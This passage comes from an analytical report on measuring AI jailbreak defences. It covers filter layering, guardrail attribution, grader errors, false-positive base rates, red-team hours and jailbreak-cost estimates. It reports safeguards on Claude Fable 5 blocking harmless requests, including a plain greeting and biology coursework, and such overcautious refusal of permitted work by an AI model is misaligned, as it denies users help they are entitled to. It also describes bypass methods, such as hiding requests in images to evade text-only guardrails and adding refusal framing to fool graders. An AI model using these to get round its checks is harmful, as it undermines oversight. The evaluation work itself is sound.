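Much jailbreak research has the opposite flaw and tests the model with no other layers. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published attacks, most of them very successful against at least one bare model, with filters added on the input and the output. One automated attack succeeded on 98% of 417 harmful requests to the model Mistral-7B. When the team added the classifier Llama Guard, only 8% of the attempts got past both the input and output checks.

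Llama Guard caught 87% of that attack's prompts and 69% of the resulting answers. If the two checks' misses were independent, 4% would pass both, but the measured figure was 8%. Adding the output check still reduced misses from 13% to 8%, a worthwhile gain from using the same classifier twice. Llama Guard flagged only 6% of harmless prompts on similar topics, while another filter, PromptGuard, caught nearly every attack but also flagged every harmless prompt.

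Most of the ten attacks were designed to beat a model, not a filter. The study is therefore good evidence that success rates against models without filters overstate how well those attacks would work against a deployed system, but weak evidence about attackers who know about the filters.

Cunningham and colleagues offer some support for mixing kinds of safeguard. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, a probe of the model's internal activity and a separate classifier picked up partly different signals, and did better together than either did alone. They used this combination as the second stage of their final system. As with Yang's rules, the added safeguard was valuable because it caught attacks the other missed, which its own catch rate doesn't measure.

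### Who earned the block

The model's own refusals are also a layer, so when a developer adds a guardrail and reports how often the combined system refuses, that rate includes refusals the guardrail did not cause.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a simple method to distinguish a guardrail's blocks from the model's own refusals. Their guardrail, a text classifier called WildGuard, checks each request before the model receives it. When it blocks a request, the model never sees it and the user gets a fixed refusal message. The team counted exact copies of that message as guardrail blocks and all other refusals as the model's own. They ran 100 harmful requests in each test and changed only what the guardrail read.

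| What the guardrail read | Guardrail's blocks | Model's own refusals | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

WildGuard can't read images, so an attacker can bypass it by putting the request in one. At the other extreme, the 99% can't occur in a deployed system, because the tester gave the guardrail the plain request instead of the attacker's disguised version. This mistake is easy to make because benchmarks often store both versions side by side. In the test programs they examined, Zhang and colleagues found code that could easily lead to this mistake, but no published result that it had clearly inflated.

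The realistic case is the middle row, where the model produced more of the refusals than the guardrail did. The guardrail's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevented. In one of the four tests behind that row, attacks succeeded 57% of the time without the guardrail and 48% with it. The guardrail blocked 28 requests, but about two-thirds of them would have failed anyway. A developer could describe this test by saying that the guardrail blocked 28% of attacks, that it produced 45% of the refusals, or that it lowered attack success by 9 percentage points. Only the last figure measures what a company gains by installing the guardrail in front of that model. Across the four tests, the gain was between 9 and 20 points.

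Alotaibi and Ahmed found a more extreme case on Llama-2. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, or 64%, yet the attacks succeeded almost exactly as often as they did with no safeguard. Nearly all the prompts it blocked were ones Llama-2 would have refused or answered harmlessly.

Knowing which safeguard stopped an attack matters most when a developer changes the model. When requests came in images, the model InternVL3 refused so many by itself that a text-only guardrail and one that reads images looked about equally good, with 91 and 100 refusals out of 100. The text-only guardrail accounted for none of the 91, and the image-reading one for 99 of the 100. With Pixtral, a model that answers many such requests, attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no guardrail, 59% and 61% with two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the one that reads images.

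A guardrail that blocks attacks today's model would refuse anyway has some value as a backup, in case an update weakens the model or someone finds a jailbreak that affects only the model. But a test on attacks the model already resists can't show whether the guardrail would stop future attacks that get past the model.

### Who judged the result

All these comparisons depend on the grader, which is usually another AI model. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) checked four automated graders against 596 answers labelled by people. One grader was the HarmBench benchmark's classifier, which was trained for the job. The other three were small general-purpose chat models given a short grading instruction.

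A grader's precision is the share of answers it flags as harmful that people also called harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Gao's figures are enough to calculate the attack success rate each grader would have given for the same answers.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Attack success it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
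| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

A developer who used the last grader would report that 97% of these attacks had failed, when people thought nearly half had succeeded. High precision does not prevent this error, because a grader that hardly ever calls anything harmful will usually be right when it does.

Gao then added harmless framing to answers that the graders had correctly called harmful, leaving the harmful text unchanged. This reversed between 57% and 100% of the chat models' verdicts, and a single sentence of refusal at the start reversed 39% to 88%. The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict in only 3.4% of cases, though an attack that used its internal calculations succeeded in 21 of 30. A safeguard that makes a model apologise before complying could therefore get a much better score without preventing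 any harm.

These are probably close to worst-case figures for chat models as graders. Gao chose small models and didn't tune the instructions, and two of the reversal rates are based on only 16 and 47 answers. *Style Over Substance* (2026) tested eight graders on 600 replies. Comments that changed only the tone reversed about 2% of correct verdicts for the two most easily swayed AI graders and at most 0.6% for the other AI graders. Those comments may also have been milder than an explicit refusal.

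The HarmBench classifier had been tested on its own benchmark's validation data, which gave it an advantage. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight graders 1,040 answers from two Llama models under one attack. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 answers that a human annotator called harmful, many of them fake news or fake reviews. Its attack success rates were 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3. OpenAI's moderation tool reversed the order, with rates of 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The annotator found little difference between the models, at 4.2% and 5.0%. As with the grader in the MLCommons benchmark, accuracy on one set of answers was a poor predictor of accuracy on another.

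Grader errors can also make safeguards look too weak. Suppose a grader wrongly calls one harmless answer in 1,000 harmful. An attacker who makes up to 1,000 independent tries, stopping at the first reported success, has a 63% chance of a false success even if every answer is harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in real tests. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request looked strongest but was the weakest after a correction for the grader's precision.

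That study used 6,642 human labels and found that four common graders did only slightly better than chance on answers produced under attack. The sample was hard because people labelled only answers that another automated grader had already called harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Using several graders didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Graders therefore have shared misses, as safeguards do.

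A grader may also refuse to grade. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the main grader declined to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. A scoring program that counts only explicit findings of harm would record all of these as failed attacks, but a second grader judged 167 of them to be successes. Counting the refusals as failures would have lowered measured attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards, and from 74% to 66% with no safeguard. Under the automated search, attack success against the guard model would have stayed at 3%, because the guard model blocked so much that the grader never refused. The error would therefore have made the guard model, the one strong safeguard, look less useful than it was.

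Grading errors are hardest to notice when the safeguard and the grader are similar models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a grader favours models that resemble it. Suppose a safeguard misses ten attacks in 100 and all ten succeed. A grader that misses 10% of harmful answers, independently of the safeguard, will find about nine of them, but one that misses the same cases as the safeguard will find none, and the developer will report a catch rate of 100%. For this reason, Bayoumi and colleagues kept the model that checks answers separate from the classifier that scored the attacks.

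## False positives and the rarity of misuse

Nearly all requests that reach a deployed safeguard are harmless, so even a safeguard that rarely blocks harmless requests can make many times more wrong blocks than correct ones. Attack tests don't measure these wrong blocks. Claude Fable 5 is a useful example because Anthropic's announcements include several figures about false positives, though none is a false positive rate.

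### The launch figure

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. Because the figure includes sessions where a malicious request triggered a classifier, as well as those where a harmless one did, it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive. It is probably close to that share, since few users are attackers.

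A session can contain one question or several hundred, so 5% of sessions isn't 5% of requests. Suppose every session has 20 requests, and each has the same independent chance q of triggering a classifier. Then

1 − (1 − q)²⁰ = 5%

and q is about 0.26%, or one request in 390. At that same rate per request, a programmer whose sessions run to 200 requests would trigger a classifier in 40% of them. If the triggers come in bursts instead, with every request in a few sessions setting off a classifier, the share of requests could be as high as the share of sessions. Nobody can convert one figure into the other without knowing how long sessions are and how the triggers cluster, and Anthropic gave only the figure for sessions.

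Complaints began within a day. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, collected several from named scientists. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Code switched to the weaker Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, including one where the only input was "hello!". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user couldn't get help with a résumé for a job in application security. Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that the question "What is protein?" also caused a downgrade, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Claburn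 that the company had made the safeguards too stringent.

Complaints show what kinds of mistake occur but not how common they are, because people whose sessions go smoothly don't file bug reports. Famulare said that no files or project content were in the session when the classifier fired, so the cause may have been something other than the typed message. A tester who sent the classifier a list of harmless prompts one at a time might have missed that fault.

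They also suggest that the burden was uneven. Suppose 1,000 people have 20 sessions each, and a classifier triggers in 1,000 of the 20,000 sessions. That 5% average could mean that each person loses one session, which would be a minor annoyance, or that 50 biologists lose all of their sessions and nobody else loses any.

Independent tests of Fable 5 looked more like the second case. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), from the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures don't contradict Anthropic's 5%, because benchmarks contain far more advanced science than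 ordinary traffic. But they are closer to what a scientist or security engineer would have experienced.

Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the overall score, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The classifiers must have stopped at least 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

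A separate safeguard, meant to stop Fable 5 from helping rivals build frontier models, was expected to affect an even smaller share of traffic. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate of about 0.03%, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations each send an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would interfere with at least roughly 30% of their requests. If they are unusually heavy users, the share would be lower. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic originally designed this safeguard to weaken answers without telling the user. People who don't know that a safeguard has affected their answers can't report a false positive, so Anthropic would have heard about very few. After protests, the company switched to a downgrade that users are told about.

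The classifier Anthropic added on June 30 put some of the burden on programmers by flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Even a small increase could matter because programming is one of the model's main uses.

### When malicious requests are rare

Computer security specialists faced the same problem with intrusion detection systems, which raise an alarm when someone seems to be breaking into a computer or network. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains it with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is the error of judging a positive result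 by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the disease is.

With base rate b, catch rate c and false positive rate f, the share of blocks that are correct is

precision = bc / [bc + (1 − b)f]

Axelsson applied this to a small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a system that detects every intrusion can raise a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000. If the system detects only 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate, its precision, the share of alarms that are real, falls from 66% to 58%. If it detects every intrusion but raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%. Some of the detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates between ten and 1,000 times higher than this installation could tolerate.

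Suppose a developer's AI model receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. The developer's safeguard catches 990 of the malicious requests, a catch rate of 99%. The table compares two possible false positive rates.

| | False positive rate 0.05% | False positive rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 990 | 990 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 50,000 | about 5 million |
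| Precision | 1.9% | 0.02% |

The developer could report the same 99% catch rate in both cases. At the lower false positive rate, the safeguard blocks about 50 harmless requests for each malicious one, and at the higher rate about 5,000. Catching all 1,000 malicious requests at the lower rate would raise precision only from 1.94% to 1.96%. To make half of all blocks correct, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about one in 100,000.

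These figures depend heavily on the base rate. If malicious requests were ten times as common, precision at the 0.05% false positive rate would be about 17%. The base rate also differs by subject and is probably higher among questions about nerve agents than among requests to fix a spreadsheet.

Even a flag that is usually wrong is very informative. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the classifier is 1,980 times as likely to flag a malicious request as a harmless one. A flag therefore raises the probability that a request is malicious from one in 100,000 to about one in 50, which is too low to justify an accusation but high enough to justify a closer look. Suppose a second classifier checks only the flagged requests, catching 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. About 980 malicious and 500 harmless requests would remain, for a precision of 66%, or less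 if the two classifiers tend to misjudge the same harmless requests. The two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built also has this advantage.

Rare misuse can also make a safeguard look better than it is. In the example, a developer could truthfully announce that at least 99.999% of the requests it allowed were harmless, but this would also be true if it had no safeguard.

A measured false positive rate depends on which harmless requests the tester chose. Axelsson discusses a large US military evaluation in which detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks while false alarm rates didn't rise. Axelsson thinks false alarms probably stayed level because the testers varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic, so the test included no unfamiliar harmless behaviour. A developer who measures false positives on the kinds of harmless prompts used in training would likewise get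 a misleadingly low rate.

### Catch rates at different thresholds

Most classifiers give each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to block. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.

Every classifier's curve runs from a catch rate and false positive rate of 0%, when it blocks nothing, to 100% for both, when it blocks everything. Flipping a coin for each request gives 50% for both, so a classifier is useful only if its curve lies above the straight line between these ends. Axelsson gives the example of a clown detector that flags anything with a large red nose, which catches every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer, a false positive.

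The next table gives points on the curves of two invented classifiers. For both, the scores of harmless and malicious requests follow bell curves of equal width, but classifier A separates the two groups better.

| False positive rate | Wrong blocks per 100 million harmless requests | Catch rate of A | Catch rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (blocks nothing) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
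| 0.05% | 50,000 | 99.0% | 75.2% |
| 1% | 1 million | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 5 million | 99.996% | 99.0% |
| 100% (blocks everything) | 100 million | 100% | 100% |

Both developers could advertise a 99% catch rate, but B makes a hundred times as many wrong blocks as A to reach it. At A's setting, B would miss about a quarter of all attacks. B's developer could also mislead people by quoting the 99% catch rate from one threshold and the 0.05% false positive rate from another, even though both figures are true. Real products can operate near the far end of the curve, as PromptGuard did in the tests by Xin and colleagues.

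Where to set the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *An Evaluation of the Minimum Expected Cost Metric for Intrusion Detection Systems* examines a method that picks the point on the curve with the lowest expected cost. In its simplest form, if a miss costs M and a wrong block costs W, the expected cost per request is

b(1 − c)M + (1 − b)fW

Suppose B's developer, with 1,000 malicious requests among 100 million, is considering a lower blocking threshold that would raise the false positive rate from 1% to 5%. The change would catch 40 more malicious requests and wrongly block about 4 million more harmless ones, or 100,000 for each extra catch. Averaged over everything B blocks at 5%, there are only about 5,000 harmless requests for each malicious one, so the average greatly understates how many harmless requests the change would block per extra catch.

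That step is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than 100,000 wrong blocks. It might be worthwhile for requests for help with a biological weapon, particularly if a wrong block just means a slightly worse answer, but it almost certainly isn't for requests to find a software flaw that free tools already detect. A developer can therefore reasonably accept many more false positives in one subject than in another, and a single false positive rate for the whole system doesn't show whether the developer has done this sensibly.

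### The August biology update

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false positives but accepted them because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. On August 7 it announced a replacement classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, with advice from internal and outside experts, and retrained it on new data. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85% across its products. Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, while queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

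Anthropic published no catch rate for the old classifier or the new one. It said only that it had verified that the new version "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Readers can't infer either catch rate from the 85% drop in biology fallbacks. If malicious requests are a tiny fraction of all biology fallbacks, the total would fall by about 85% whether the new classifier caught all of those requests or none.

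The two invented classifiers illustrate two changes Anthropic might have made. Raising B's threshold until its false positive rate drops from 5% to 1% removes 80% of the wrong blocks, but the catch rate falls from 99% to 95%. Replacing B with A can remove 99% of the wrong blocks without lowering the catch rate. Anthropic describes some of both changes. Its diagram shows the boundary moving so that more requests get through, and it says the new classifier is better at telling benign queries from dual-use ones. A real improvement is plausible, since the old classifier blocked nearly the whole subject and even a modest ability to recognise homework would remove many false positives at little risk. To confirm it, Anthropic would have to run both classifiers on the same attacks and publish the two catch rates.

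Anthropic calls a block a false positive when the content is outside what the classifier is meant to block. A vaccine researcher's question about virology is within that scope, so blocking it does not count as a false positive, even if the researcher's purpose is harmless. An 85% reduction in false positives may therefore not have helped that researcher.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, applies the 85% to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August post applied it to all biology-related fallbacks. Both statements could be roughly true if most of those fallbacks came from elementary questions, but a professional biologist would read them very differently.

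Users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5. Some of that reduction came from more precise classifiers, and some from a decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards had restricted. Anthropic doesn't say how much each contributed. A change of policy can be a sensible way to spare defenders, but it doesn't make the classifier better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. The change also helps only some security staff, since requests for penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to Opus models.

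For people whose work remains restricted, Anthropic offers access programmes that check who they are and then relax some safeguards. Vetting lowers the base rate of misuse, because a verified hospital researcher is much less likely to be an attacker than an anonymous user who sends the same question. It can therefore reduce false positives that no classifier could avoid by reading the text alone. But scientists outside the programmes don't benefit, and when Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organizations could get access to its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1.

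### What happens after a block

A developer can answer much of this by pointing out that low precision isn't necessarily a failure. If a wrong block only means that a slightly weaker model answers, 50 of them may be acceptable to stop one serious attack. Anthropic made a similar argument at launch, calling an answer from Opus 4.8 a far better experience than an outright refusal. The GPQA Diamond results support this, because the combined system still got 93.18% right when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. A student with similar questions would have lost little.

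A block is more disruptive in long tasks and in software built on Anthropic's programming interface. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that such software received a plain refusal unless the developer had switched on the fallback. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks in which Opus 4.8 took over, though the second group may also have been harder. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* mentions users whose sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Someone an hour into a job with an agent loses more from a block than someone who has asked one question.

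Low precision becomes unacceptable when a block leads to a ban or a police report. At 1.9% precision, a developer that closed an account after a single flag would ban about 50 innocent users for every attacker, assuming each flagged request came from a different account. If it reported every flag to the police, about 98 of every 100 reports would concern innocent people, and investigators would soon stop taking the reports seriously. Axelsson cites research on power station and factory operators suggesting that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Burglars have long exploited this by tackling an alarm during business hours, when guards are used to ignoring it.

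Ignoring every flag would be no better than acting on every one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes the case that acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare, and that ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless. A developer can instead match the response to the strength of the evidence, with a fallback after one flag, human review after several, and a ban only if the review finds misuse. A drawback of review is that someone has to store the conversations. Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning tests on Fable 5 because of this retention.

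Skipping the review and banning anyone who gets three flags can ban harmless users, because false positives tend to hit the same people repeatedly. If false positives struck at random 0.05% of the time, a harmless user who sent 1,000 requests would have a 1.4% chance of three or more. The chance is higher for someone whose work or account keeps setting off the classifier. Famulare would have reached three flags by opening three sessions and typing "hello!" in each. Before using such a rule, a developer needs to measure precision for accounts as well as requests, by having people review a sample of the accounts that reach three flags.

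## Measuring the hours and dollars needed to break a safeguard

Blocks, reviews and bans protect a model partly by making attacks slower and more expensive. Some testers measure that effect directly by counting the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak or estimating what the search would cost an attacker. Expert time is harder to inflate than a catch rate. A tester can raise a catch rate by adding easily blocked attacks to the test, but these add little to expert time because an expert who is trying to get in soon drops methods that don't work.

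### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published both catch rates and hours for its constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. Claude may help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly restricted chemicals. Anthropic used the rules to generate training examples for the classifiers, which screen inputs and outputs.

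The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic describes this as blocking 95% of attacks. That figure is (86 − 4.4)/86, the share of otherwise successful attacks that the classifiers stopped, so it excludes the 14% that failed without them. The classifiers also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then offered rewards to anyone who could break the system, and participants found one universal jailbreak, which no one could have predicted from the 95% catch rate.

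The next generation, from January 2026, is Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system. Judging each answer together with its request cut human attackers' successes by more than half but took 50% more computation. A first stage that needs little computation reduced the whole system's extra computation to about 1%. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

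Red-teamers, people who attack a system with its developer's permission, spent more than 1,700 hours on the new system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reports a rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, but that rate depends heavily on how many hopeless attempts people made, so the hours are more informative.

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour. If they find none in T hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/T, just as it is 3/n for n attempts without a miss. For 1,700 hours, the bound is about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours. Ten similar attackers working full-time could therefore still find one in a week and a half, on average. The calculation unrealistically assumes that all hours of attack are equally productive.

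### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has attacked many companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried, but the time needed varied widely. For two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from one and more than 7 hours from the other, about 40 times as long.

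The two times measure somewhat different work. In the 10-minute test, the expert found and applied an attack that was already public, while in the 7-hour test the expert had to invent one. If somebody published the invented attack, the next person might need only minutes to break the same safeguard.

The times also depend on what the expert asks for. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, describes one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improve. If so, the fortyfold increase probably understates how much the safeguards improved, because the later model faced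 better-prepared attackers.

In February 2026 the institute published a new attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which CNAS describes as the strongest yet against models whose internal workings the attacker can't see. In April its testers found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version, so the six-hour figure applies only to the version its testers attacked.

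### Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5

When Fable 5 returned after the export controls, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published at launch, is consistent with that statement but shows that it depends heavily on the definition of a universal jailbreak. The card defines one as a jailbreak that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, and its test tasks range from a few actions to long sequences of actions by an agent.

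The UK institute's testers had a jailbreak within a few hours. It got answers to single questions on offensive security topics, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. With about two more days of work, they extended it to agents and sometimes got several malicious steps in a row, but they couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long task. They were still modifying the attack when Fable 5 launched.

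This jailbreak was not universal under Anthropic's definition. In its trends report, the institute defines a universal jailbreak as one that works across a range of malicious requests. The single-question version may well meet that definition, though the institute doesn't call it universal in the system card. Anthropic's statement can therefore be true even though a few hours of expert work produced answers to a variety of forbidden questions. How much that matters depends on the harm. Someone who needs an agent to carry out a long attack gains little from a jailbreak that fails partway, but a skilled hacker stuck on one problem may need only one answer.

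Several other groups tested the same safeguards, in most cases on Claude Opus 4.8 with a very similar set of classifiers.

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step tasks |
| Public competition | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private competition | 2,000 submissions | None |
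| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak, and about five on the institute's February attack | One exploit of a Firefox flaw, some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | None |

People in the public competition spent hundreds of times as long as the institute's testers spent in their first few hours, and achieved less. But their job was harder, because they had to complete whole tasks, had no programming access to automate their attacks, and couldn't go back a step after being blocked. The institute's testers combined manual and automated methods and could count an answer to a single question as progress. Because of these differences, hours spent in the competition can't be converted into hours of the institute's testing.

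Anthropic's automated attacker, which could undo a blocked step and try again, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks. With their usual safeguards, Opus 4.8 completed 57% and Opus 4.7 completed 73%. The attacker, tasks and limits were the same for every model, so this comparison is much more reliable than one between results from different teams. The results support Anthropic's view that Fable 5's safeguards are a large improvement.

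Anthropic expects these classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute's results fall short of that for single questions and are consistent with it for complete long tasks. The institute warns against using its times to rank Fable 5, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to agents. The figures of "a few hours" for Fable 5 and "six hours" for GPT-5.5 therefore don't show that Fable 5 was weaker.

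### FAR.AI's leaderboard

To compare models, testers need to run the same attacks on each. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which ranks four companies' flagship models by how much it would cost to find a universal jailbreak. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, adapting most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums and developing a few themselves. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

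The attacks had 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the goals were technical requests for information that is dangerous in itself. The other half were less technical requests with an openly stated harmful purpose.

Trying every combination on every goal and all four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the team used two screens. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight goals in a domain, then on at least half of 24 other goals. Combinations that passed both screens were tested on all 72 goals, and those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks. A combination with a true success rate of 75% passes the first screen about 97% of the time, while one with a true rate of 20% passes about 6% of the time. The screens therefore save a lot of money and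 reject few good combinations.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to be sampling error. The costs need more care, because two sources describe the $58 figure for Grok 4.5 differently. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew out harmful information in every domain. But the technical report gives $58 as the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and no combination was universal against Grok 4.5 in biology.

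The grader may partly explain the biology result. Timm and colleagues compared their automated grading with human labels on 600 responses, and it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only about 67% on average and usually fail the 75% rule. The grader may miss fewer answers from the best jailbreaks, since ten biological jailbreaks passed the same rule against the older Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 and Gemini also blocked at least 80% of plain biological requests before the model had answered, so they have some protection there. But finding no universal jailbreak is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the grader missed 11% of the successful jailbreaks.

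Grading errors are unlikely to explain why the strongest models resisted the attacks. The human labellers read 100 random responses from GPT-5.5 and 100 from Claude Opus 4.7, two earlier models that had rarely been jailbroken in trial runs, and found no successful jailbreak in either set.

### Turning a search into a price

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also modelled someone who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works reliably. Roughly,

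cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

The modelled attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. Confirming a combination that passes takes 103 attempts, enough to distinguish an 85% success rate from a 75% one with reasonable confidence.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one combination in 100 is universal, and 6% of all combinations pass the screen. The attacker then makes about 14 attempts per combination and tries 100 combinations on average, which costs roughly $70. Without the screen, every combination would take 103 attempts and the search would cost $515. The full formula also gives a higher cost if the successful jailbreaks are all variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate ways to succeed.

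The estimated cost of breaking a safeguard depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, the same attacks on the same safeguard give a simple average of $24, an estimated $206 for an attacker who screens, and $954 for one who does not screen. The models ranked in the same order in every variation that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than any of the dollar figures.

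The $14,200 figure is a lower bound, because a search that finds no universal jailbreak can't give an average cost per jailbreak. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, the 95% upper bound on the universal share is 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one. FAR.AI converts a bound of this kind into dollars and gets the same $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini in biology. The number reflects how long FAR.AI searched, so it can't show which of those safeguards is strongest.

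FAR.AI also slightly overstates the bound when it says that an attacker would have to spend at least this much, because the bound applies to the average cost. If 0.3% of combinations were universal, about a quarter of attackers would find one within their first 100 tries, for less than a third of the average cost.

### A pass is only a minimum
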